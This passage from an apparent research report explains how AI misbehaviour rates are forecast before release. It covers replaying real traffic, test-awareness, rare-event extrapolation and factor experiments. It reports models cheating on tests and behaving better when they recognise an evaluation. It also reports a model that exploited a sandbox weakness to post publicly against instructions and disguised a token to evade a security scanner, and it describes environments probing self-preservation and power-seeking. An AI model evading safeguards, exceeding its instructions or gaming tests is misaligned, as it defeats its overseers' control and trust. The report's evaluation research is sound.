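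For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a forecast that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. An audit of the real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample size. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds raises the chance of missing any of them to 5%.

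The calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times or more. Nobody has tested that assumption on more than one example. An audit that missed a subtle kind of dishonesty would also report finding nothing.

### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Replaying a chat is fairly simple, because the model mostly needs the text. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, each depending on files and servers that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict.

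Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. This model could see what the tools had returned in the original task, look up similar calls from other tasks, run commands in a copy of the code from the right date, and read from network services without changing anything.

To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4 judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones.

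This is good evidence that the largest source of error in the chat forecasts can shrink. It doesn't yet show that the method can forecast a new agent's behaviour, because a replay with the same model can rely heavily on what the tools returned the first time. The researchers note that those earlier results help less when a new model takes a very different path through the task.

### Can models tell tests from real use?

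Prompts from real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real conversations, in replays of those conversations, and in a range of ordinary tests.

A separate copy of GPT-5.2 first classified each transcript by whether it came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

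A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the original reasoning for signs that it did. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. It reasoned about oversight or grading more broadly in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and 62% of the scheming tests.

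Test awareness also depends on the choice of inputs, and the 26.8% figure comes largely from one test. Of the 15 scheming tests, the one about sabotaging a safety evaluation supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 44% of them. It never did so in eight of the other tests. If all 15 had counted equally, the figure would have been under 5%, which is still far above the rate in real use.

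Forecasts from some safety tests could be too pessimistic about real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a substantial difference, raising its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real situations was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

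At least one newer model does seem to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the stated purpose matters most. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, so its low cheating rate in obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

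If models increasingly adjust their behaviour in this way, prompts from real traffic will become more valuable, because a model that can't tell a test from real use can't behave better only in the test. But Williams and colleagues found the similarity in ordinary chats, and they didn't measure whether GPT-5.2 would recognise a replay of the rare, dangerous situations that matter most for safety.

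### A version for outsiders

Outsiders can't repeat the main study without OpenAI's private data, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the real rates.

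Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would show less of a behaviour in real use 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone without access to OpenAI's conversations could therefore roughly tell common problems from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which model is better on a particular problem.

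*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Old prompts can also reveal some new failures. The WildChat prompts reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, although people wrote them before the behaviour existed.

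Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes it harder to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times larger than for the other behaviours. That ratio can't be on the same scale as the average error of 3.6 times, which includes the same six behaviours, so it is safer to treat it as a sign of a large gap than as a measurement. The gap exists because few of the sampled conversations give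 a model long tasks or tools. About two-thirds contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Public prompts allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

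Models rank almost identically on brief everyday chats and elaborate scenarios about deception, which is surprising. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday failures may reflect a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures. Some of the agreement could also arise because newer models tend to do better on both measures. The judge came from OpenAI and may have favoured its own family of models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The result concerns only ranks, and two methods can rank models identically while giving very different rates.

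### What old conversations can't reveal

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation routinely. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it again estimated rates of disallowed content on real traffic. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still listed the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. OpenAI needs the other methods because some failures are too rare for deployment simulation to measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and rarer behaviour requires other statistical methods.

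A larger sample would help forecast rare failures in familiar situations, but not failures in situations that the old conversations don't contain. Users change what they ask for when a product gains a new tool or when a model becomes good enough for work they wouldn't have given it before. The GPT-5 releases involved no such jump in tools or ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after one.

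OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a jump of this kind in a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions asked for them to be posted publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

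In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It wrote in its reasoning and in comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI doesn't say whether deployment simulation was among the tests that missed these failures, but replaying old tasks might miss them. If earlier models stopped at the first barrier, their conversations contain few records of what lies beyond it. A simulated sandbox also has only the weaknesses that its builders, or the model imitating it, put there, so it can't show whether a new model would exploit a real weakness that nobody knows about.

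OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved, the replay could show that the safeguards had improved, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. To forecast that from traffic, OpenAI would first have needed a representative record of people using a model that could work for days.

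## How can a prediction cover rare behaviour?

Replaying real traffic can measure a behaviour only if it occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages, but popular models answer billions of messages a day. To forecast rarer behaviour, researchers can measure how close a model comes to it and extrapolate, or deliberately test risky prompts and correct the estimate for that choice. Researchers have used both approaches to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by counting. But if the tested prompts omit a kind of prompt that appears in real use, the forecast can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

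Suppose a model never misbehaves on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts. Its true rate of misbehaviour could still be 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would misbehave about 3 million times over a billion prompts. Even a larger test may not be enough. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but 10 billion prompts in real use would include about 100.

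### Rare prompts and rare answers

A rate of one in a million can arise in very different ways. One prompt in a million might trigger the behaviour every time, or every prompt might trigger it once in a million answers. The average is the same, but the chance of seeing at least one case depends on the test:

| Test | One prompt in a million always triggers it | Every prompt triggers it once in a million answers |
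|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1,000 answers to each | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 prompts, one answer to each | 63% | 63% |

Repeating a prompt helps a tester find answers the model rarely gives to it, but doesn't help find the rare prompts that trigger a behaviour. A developer who finds those prompts can train the model on them. If the behaviour instead occurs rarely on every prompt, there are no particular prompts to target.

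Jones and colleagues therefore forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one case when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

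Over a million prompts, both models in the table have an aggregate risk of about 63%. With a 50% threshold, the behaviour frequency is one in a million for the model with rare prompts and zero for the other. Anyone predicting that a behaviour "will be rare" therefore needs to specify which quantity they mean.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand or one in a trillion. A test without a single failure can therefore still show how close the model came. The method of Jones and colleagues uses this information in four steps:

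1. Draw a set of prompts at random, for example 1,000, and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

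The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel family, ln S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores are in this family, partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

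On this assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. To take invented figures, suppose the line fitted to a 1,000-prompt test gives the one-in-100 prompt a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 prompt a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

| One prompt in | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer |
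|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Here a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5. The worst of the 1,000 tested prompts would produce a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of a million prompts would do so about once in 15.

Small errors in the line's slope lead to large errors in the forecast. With the one-in-1,000 prompt unchanged, the forecast for a million prompts would be 18% if the line had put the one-in-100 prompt at 10⁻⁷, and 0.9% if it had put that prompt at 10⁻⁵. The line is based on only ten scores, so a different random sample of prompts can change the forecast considerably.

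### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude models would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging whole answers.

The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10, so some of the others must have missed by far more. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of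 10.

The forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, while the bell curve was off by a factor of at least 2,000. For aggregate risk over up to 500,000 prompts, the average error was a factor of about 20.

In a second set of experiments, on misaligned actions, the researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and manners. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model's own data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method. Forecasts matter most when no tested prompt has yet made the misaligned option the more likely one, and in those cases the two methods' errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18.

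In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In some trials, every tested prompt had an elicitation probability below 50%, but a later prompt had one above 50%. The method forecast this in 75% of those trials.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. In the invented example, the forecast for a billion prompts would be 45%, but no experiment has shown that the line stays straight that far.

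### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the method needs a straight tail and a representative sample. Many common distributions, including the bell curve, have tails that bend. The sample may also lack the riskiest kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any, while a million prompts in real use will include about ten. If the test includes none, the line describes only the other prompts. A better curve won't help if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

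The method also tends to overestimate risk because it treats the highest of 1,000 scores as typical of a one-in-1,001 prompt, when the top prompt in a random sample is usually rarer than that. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous substances were too low only 34% of the time.

Real users' prompts gave the opposite result. Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat messages that the collection marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a set of only 2,050. Forecasts can therefore be inaccurate even within the tested range of three orders of magnitude.

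One proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where small models had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Training on forecast accuracy alone can be dangerous, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without a safeguard, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks updates that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk, and with this safeguard the worst-case risk fell. The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters, so the approach has not been tested on the strongest models.

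### Testing risky prompts and reweighting

A tester can also choose risky prompts more often than users would send them, then give each result less weight. This is *importance sampling*. If q(x) is the probability with which the tester picks prompt x, the rate over the intended distribution D is

r(D) = Σ q(x) · [D(x)/q(x)] · p(x)

The q(x) terms cancel, so the formula reduces to the ordinary definition of a rate. In practice, the tester samples from q and counts each case of misbehaviour as D(x)/q(x) cases.

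Take the invented model that misbehaves on 0.02% of ordinary requests, 5% of goal conflicts and 60% of conflicts with a threat. A tester runs 1,000 prompts in the stress-test mix but wants the rate for the everyday mix, which is about 0.03%:

| Kind of request | Prompts tested | Expected cases | Weight of each case | Contribution to the everyday rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.02 | 9.99 | 0.0200% |
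| Goal conflict | 300 | 15 | 0.003 | 0.0045% |
| Goal conflict and threat | 600 | 360 | 0.00017 | 0.0060% |

The contributions add up to the right answer, but a single test will nearly always give a wrong one. In 98% of tests, none of the 100 ordinary requests produces misbehaviour, and the estimate is about 0.01%, a third of the true rate. In most of the rest, one ordinary request produces misbehaviour, and its weight of 9.99 raises the estimate to about 1%, more than 30 times too high. These errors arise because the tester over-sampled the most dramatic requests, while two-thirds of the misbehaviour in everyday use comes from ordinary ones.

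Reweighting works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the behaviour can occur, so it could not have made up for leaving out ordinary requests altogether. It also requires knowing D. If conflicts with a threat turn out to be ten times as common as the tester assumed, new weights will correct the estimate without new tests, but the tester can't learn from the test results how common these conflicts are.

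### Estimating a probability without finding an example

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, study this problem in a setting where the input distribution D is specified exactly. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

The researchers used three very small language models and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

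One family of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and reweights them. One version adjusts the odds of each input token separately. Another changes an input one token at a time and favours changes that make the target more likely. Because D has an exact formula, the researchers can calculate the weights, which they couldn't do for real users' messages.

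The other family, *activation extrapolation*, can estimate how often the target occurs without finding an input that triggers it. It records the model's internal activity on random inputs, fits a distribution to the recordings, and calculates how often activity from that distribution should produce the target. The main version splits each recording into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so n recordings yield n² artificial ones, and 65,000 yield more than 4 billion. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the procedure only makes them uncorrelated.

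Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it can't work in some cases. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. A similar problem could arise with a model that misbehaves only when it sees convincing evidence that its training is over, if no tester can produce that evidence.

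Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both families of methods. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest targets and so estimated their probability as zero. The independence assumption mainly caused overestimates. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

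The best method depended on how heavily the scoring rule penalized underestimates relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton scored estimates with R − ln R − 1, where R is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives only 1.4. Parulekar and Liu's method often did best when the two penalties were about equal. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that assumes independence could do best, because it tended to overestimate.

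A third approach reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often models write extremely long answers. They ran 1,000 random prompts, kept the tenth with the longest answers, and generated variations of those prompts whose answers stayed above the same cutoff length. They then repeated the process. After three such steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. Each step kept a tenth of the prompts, so the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%. This took 3,700 runs, in which random sampling would have produced about one such answer. The approach needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, as answer length does, and it is less clear which mild behaviours lead towards blackmail.

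### Rare answers to a single prompt

Reweighting can apply to answers as well as prompts. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of a model by adding to its internal activity a pattern associated with harmful answers. They sample from this version, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The resulting estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

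The unsafe version has to be able to give every harmful answer the original could, or the estimate will miss some. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models, or use the unsafe one to generate only the beginning of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Grading errors matter even more when the behaviour is rare. With plain counting, a grader that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers makes a one-in-10,000 behaviour look about 11 times as common as it is, and reweighting still relies on the grader.

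Pernice and Aranguri blend an unsafe version of the model with the original in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the unblended original. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original's share grows. They tested the method on requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row, trying to identify those it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. This shows that the method can sort requests by risk on one small model, but the accuracy of its estimated rates remains unproven.

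Even an exact figure for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a separate model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the riskiest rewording. Such changes are compatible with the small effects of paraphrase on average behaviour, because an average depends mostly on the few wordings with high probabilities. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million barely affects it.

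The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst-query risk among the rest, with good results. Because they divided the rewordings at random, most requests had rewordings in both groups. That makes the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to requests nobody has tested.

### When real prompts differ from the sample

Changing the input distribution can matter more than any refinement of the method. Eshra and colleagues ran the same models on random prompts from different generators. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote at least 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of the prompts from one generator and 0.93% of those from another. For Mistral 7B, the same kind of switch raised the share from 1.9% to 9.0%. Since switching generators can raise or lower the share, no standard correction would convert one generator's result into another's.

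Jones and colleagues assume that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution, and they didn't study what happens when they don't. They suggest sampling test prompts from past use or a small public trial. Later prompts may still differ, because people find new uses for a better model and attackers adapt their prompts to it.

Checking that the two sets of prompts look alike offers little protection. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases. For example, adding a new kind of prompt that makes up two in every N hardly changes the overall distribution when N is large. But N prompts from the new distribution will contain two of that kind on average, and those two can be far riskier than anything in the sample.

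A forecaster can allow for a limited shift by stating how large it might be. Suppose prompts above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in real use as in the sample. Then the risk level that one in a million real prompts exceeds is no higher than the level that one in 10 million sampled prompts exceeds. In the invented extrapolation, this raises the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to about 16%. If the forecast fails, the two sides can check whether risky prompts exceeded the stated limit or the line was wrong. But the forecaster needs evidence for the limit, and no multiple covers a dangerous kind of prompt that the sampled distribution could never produce.

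## Can a prediction name a trait or an effect instead of a rate?

A rate describes behaviour on one mix of prompts, and forecasters often don't know what the mix will be. They can instead try to predict something that stays the same when the mix changes. One candidate is an *effect*, the change in behaviour when one feature of the prompt changes. Another is a *trait*, a lasting tendency such as caution about risk, which a forecaster could use to predict how a model will act on many tasks.

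Both approaches help, within limits. An effect can have the same direction under every mix of prompts, although its size usually depends on the mix. A trait could in principle predict behaviour on tasks nobody has tested, but the trait scores measured so far change with the system prompt and the choice of questions.

### Varying twelve features independently

Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed a plan they had registered in advance to measure effects in 23 models and 11 simulated workplaces, or environments. Each environment gives the model an opportunity for unsanctioned behaviour, meaning an action that violates norms or people's intentions. For example, a model that picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive could suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model.

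The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", because they affect what an agent pursuing its own goals would gain or risk by misbehaving:

- whether the system prompt gives the model a goal
- whether the model's goal conflicts with those of the people around it
- whether the model faces a threat, such as replacement
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose
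- whether people can see its reasoning.

The six "non-strategic" factors are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the name of the tag around the model's reasoning.

Each run used a randomly chosen value for every factor, independently of the others. A threat was therefore as likely to appear with human review as without it, which let the researchers separate the two effects. They collected 628,653 runs and fitted this formula, called a logistic regression:

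P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − c₂(F₂) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

P is the probability of unsanctioned behaviour. The number b sets the baseline for a particular model and environment, and c₁(F₁) is the amount that the first factor adds or subtracts at its current value.

### Odds ratios

The formula is simpler in terms of *odds*, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 20% chance has odds of 0.25. Changing one factor multiplies the odds by a fixed number, the *odds ratio*, whatever the baseline and the other factors are.

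Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to percentage-point differences. A rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four points. An odds ratio of about 2 describes a rise from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to 98%.

The institute's plain-language summary, UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, reports that giving a model a goal, or creating a goal conflict, had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. Its effect on the rate depends on where the rate starts:

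| Rate before | Rate after | Increase in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.49 times |
| 20% | 27% | 1.36 times |
| 50% | 60% | 1.20 times |
| 90% | 93% | 1.03 times |

The summary also describes an odds ratio of 1.5 as roughly a 1.5-fold increase in the rate. That is accurate only when the rate is low, and *Pitfalls of using the risk ratio in meta‐analysis*, which discusses the same issue in medicine, puts the limit at about 10%. In the institute's data, models misbehaved in 21% of all runs and in about half of the runs in some environments. In *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) found five published drug and treatment trials in which the odds ratio differed from the ratio of the rates by more than 100%.

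The choice of scale matters even more when a forecaster applies an effect to a new situation. In this report's invented example, a threat raises the misbehaviour rate from 5% to 60% when a model has a goal conflict. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the effect of adding a threat to ordinary requests, where the rate is 0.02%. The predicted rate is about 0.6% if the odds ratio stays the same, 0.24% if the rate again grows twelvefold, and 55% if it again rises by 55 points.

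The original measurement doesn't show which of these is right. *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment* (Wang, Boissel and Nony, 2009) makes this point about medical treatments, where neither a constant odds ratio nor a constant ratio of rates has a theoretical basis. A forecaster who predicts the size of an effect therefore has to name the scale.

### Why measure changes at all?

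Järviniemi and colleagues argue that changes in behaviour help distinguish between explanations that predict the same rate. Suppose a new training method makes a model interfere less often with attempts to shut it down. The method may have weakened the model's self-preservation, or it may have made the model less willing to interfere with any process people have set up. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. Researchers can look for evidence of self-preservation by testing whether the model interferes more often when doing so would save it.

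A forecaster who predicts an effect also doesn't have to predict the baseline, which can vary widely even between closely related models. In one email environment, the unsanctioned rate was 6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 89% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A forecaster who expected the same rate from all three would have been badly wrong, but could still have been right about whether a goal conflict would raise the rate.

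Baselines are particularly uninformative in this study because the researchers had tuned the environments to produce misbehaviour, which may make them unlike ordinary use.

### Which effects were consistent?

To test whether effects had the expected direction, the researchers fitted the formula separately to each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. Goal instructions and goal conflicts raised unsanctioned behaviour, as expected, in 92% of the cases where their effect was statistically significant.

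Instructions against misalignment and instructions about independence also had fairly consistent effects in the expected direction. Threats and claims about the privacy of the model's reasoning had less consistent effects. The effects of human review and of whether the action would succeed were even less consistent, and less often large. The weak effect of success is some evidence that the models weren't choosing actions mainly for their consequences, although the researchers note that the clues they gave about success were often subtle.

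Some effects depended on who made the model. Adding irrelevant material raised unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's and barely changed it in Google's. A prediction that irrelevant material will increase unsanctioned behaviour would therefore need to name the developer.

Other details mattered so little that a forecaster could probably ignore them. Changing the name of the reasoning tag had very small effects, and minor changes such as rephrasing the user's instructions had practically none. Other researchers have also found that careful paraphrasing has small effects on average.

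The 92% figure is good evidence about direction, but it leaves out every case without a detectable effect. Some models misbehaved too rarely for any effect to show. GPT-5 never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did in nine. A prediction that a goal conflict will raise misbehaviour therefore needs a rule for scoring environments where the rate is zero with and without the conflict. The 11 environments are also variations on only six basic scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 11 separate scenarios would.

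### About half strategic, half not

The researchers also asked how much of the explained variation in behaviour came from strategic factors. They measured how much adding the strategic factors improved the fit of a formula with no factors, and of one that already had the non-strategic factors. They then averaged the two improvements and divided that average by the improvement from all 12 factors together.

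The strategic share averaged slightly over half, and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. UK AISI thinks this suggests that models behave partly as if they were pursuing goals at odds with their users', and that things this theory wouldn't predict also influence them substantially.

The share itself would make a poor forecast because, as UK AISI acknowledges, a different selection of factors might have given a different split. For example, replacing the date with a more influential factor could have lowered the strategic share without any change in the models. The forecaster would no longer have to choose a mix of prompts, but would have to make a similar choice of factors.

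### When one factor changes the effect of another

The formula assumes that each factor has the same odds ratio whatever the other factors are. If that is wrong, the average effect depends on how often each combination of factors appears. Suppose a threat multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 4 when the system prompt gives the model a goal and has no effect otherwise. If a share s of prompts includes a goal, the average odds ratio (the geometric mean) is 4ˢ.

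In the institute's runs, 89% of system prompts included a goal where the environment allowed one, so the average would be about 3.4. In a product where 10% of prompts included a goal, the average would be about 1.15. The researchers deliberately used more of the conditions they expected to cause misbehaviour, and they note that no choice of proportions is the natural one.

Little is known about how common such interactions are. Twelve factors make 66 pairs, and the researchers ran only an exploratory check on three of these pairs, all involving whether the action would succeed. They found no significant interactions. They expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and thought many would average out across models and environments. That may be true, but a company that uses one model for one job needs to know the effect for that model and job, and an average over many environments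 could be wrong for it.

Effects differed between environments. In one, a user asks the model to email a colleague to oppose a purchase of computer chips, and not sending the email counts as unsanctioned behaviour. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but when there was one, they often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible given the stakes.

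This environment strongly influenced the results. When the researchers excluded it and three others where it was also debatable whether the action was "unsanctioned", the effects of goals and goal conflicts became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. The directions of the effects stayed about as consistent, so a forecast of direction would have held even if a forecast of size had failed.

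An interaction can even reverse an effect. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports simulations in which researchers varied what share of a group's agents had received a safety intervention. The effect of that share on the group's behaviour reversed between Japanese and English. The study was exploratory and nobody had predicted the reversal, so the result needs replicating, but it shows why an effect measured in one language may be a poor guide to another.

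The odds ratio for a mix of prompts can differ from the ratio for each prompt even without interactions. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time on half of its prompts and 90% of the time on the other half, and a threat multiplies the odds by 4 on every prompt. The two rates rise to about 31% and 97%, so the average rises from 50% to 64%. The odds ratio from those averages is only about 1.8.

The direction of an effect is safer to predict. If a threat raises the probability of misbehaviour on every prompt, it raises the overall rate however the prompts are weighted, because an average of positive changes is positive.

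Two other results suggest caution about using the measured effects to predict individual cases. The researchers reran some combinations of factors 30 times to estimate how much of the variation any formula based on those factors could predict. A fuller version of their formula, which added details specific to each environment, captured about half of this predictable variation on average, and the 12-factor version often captured much less.

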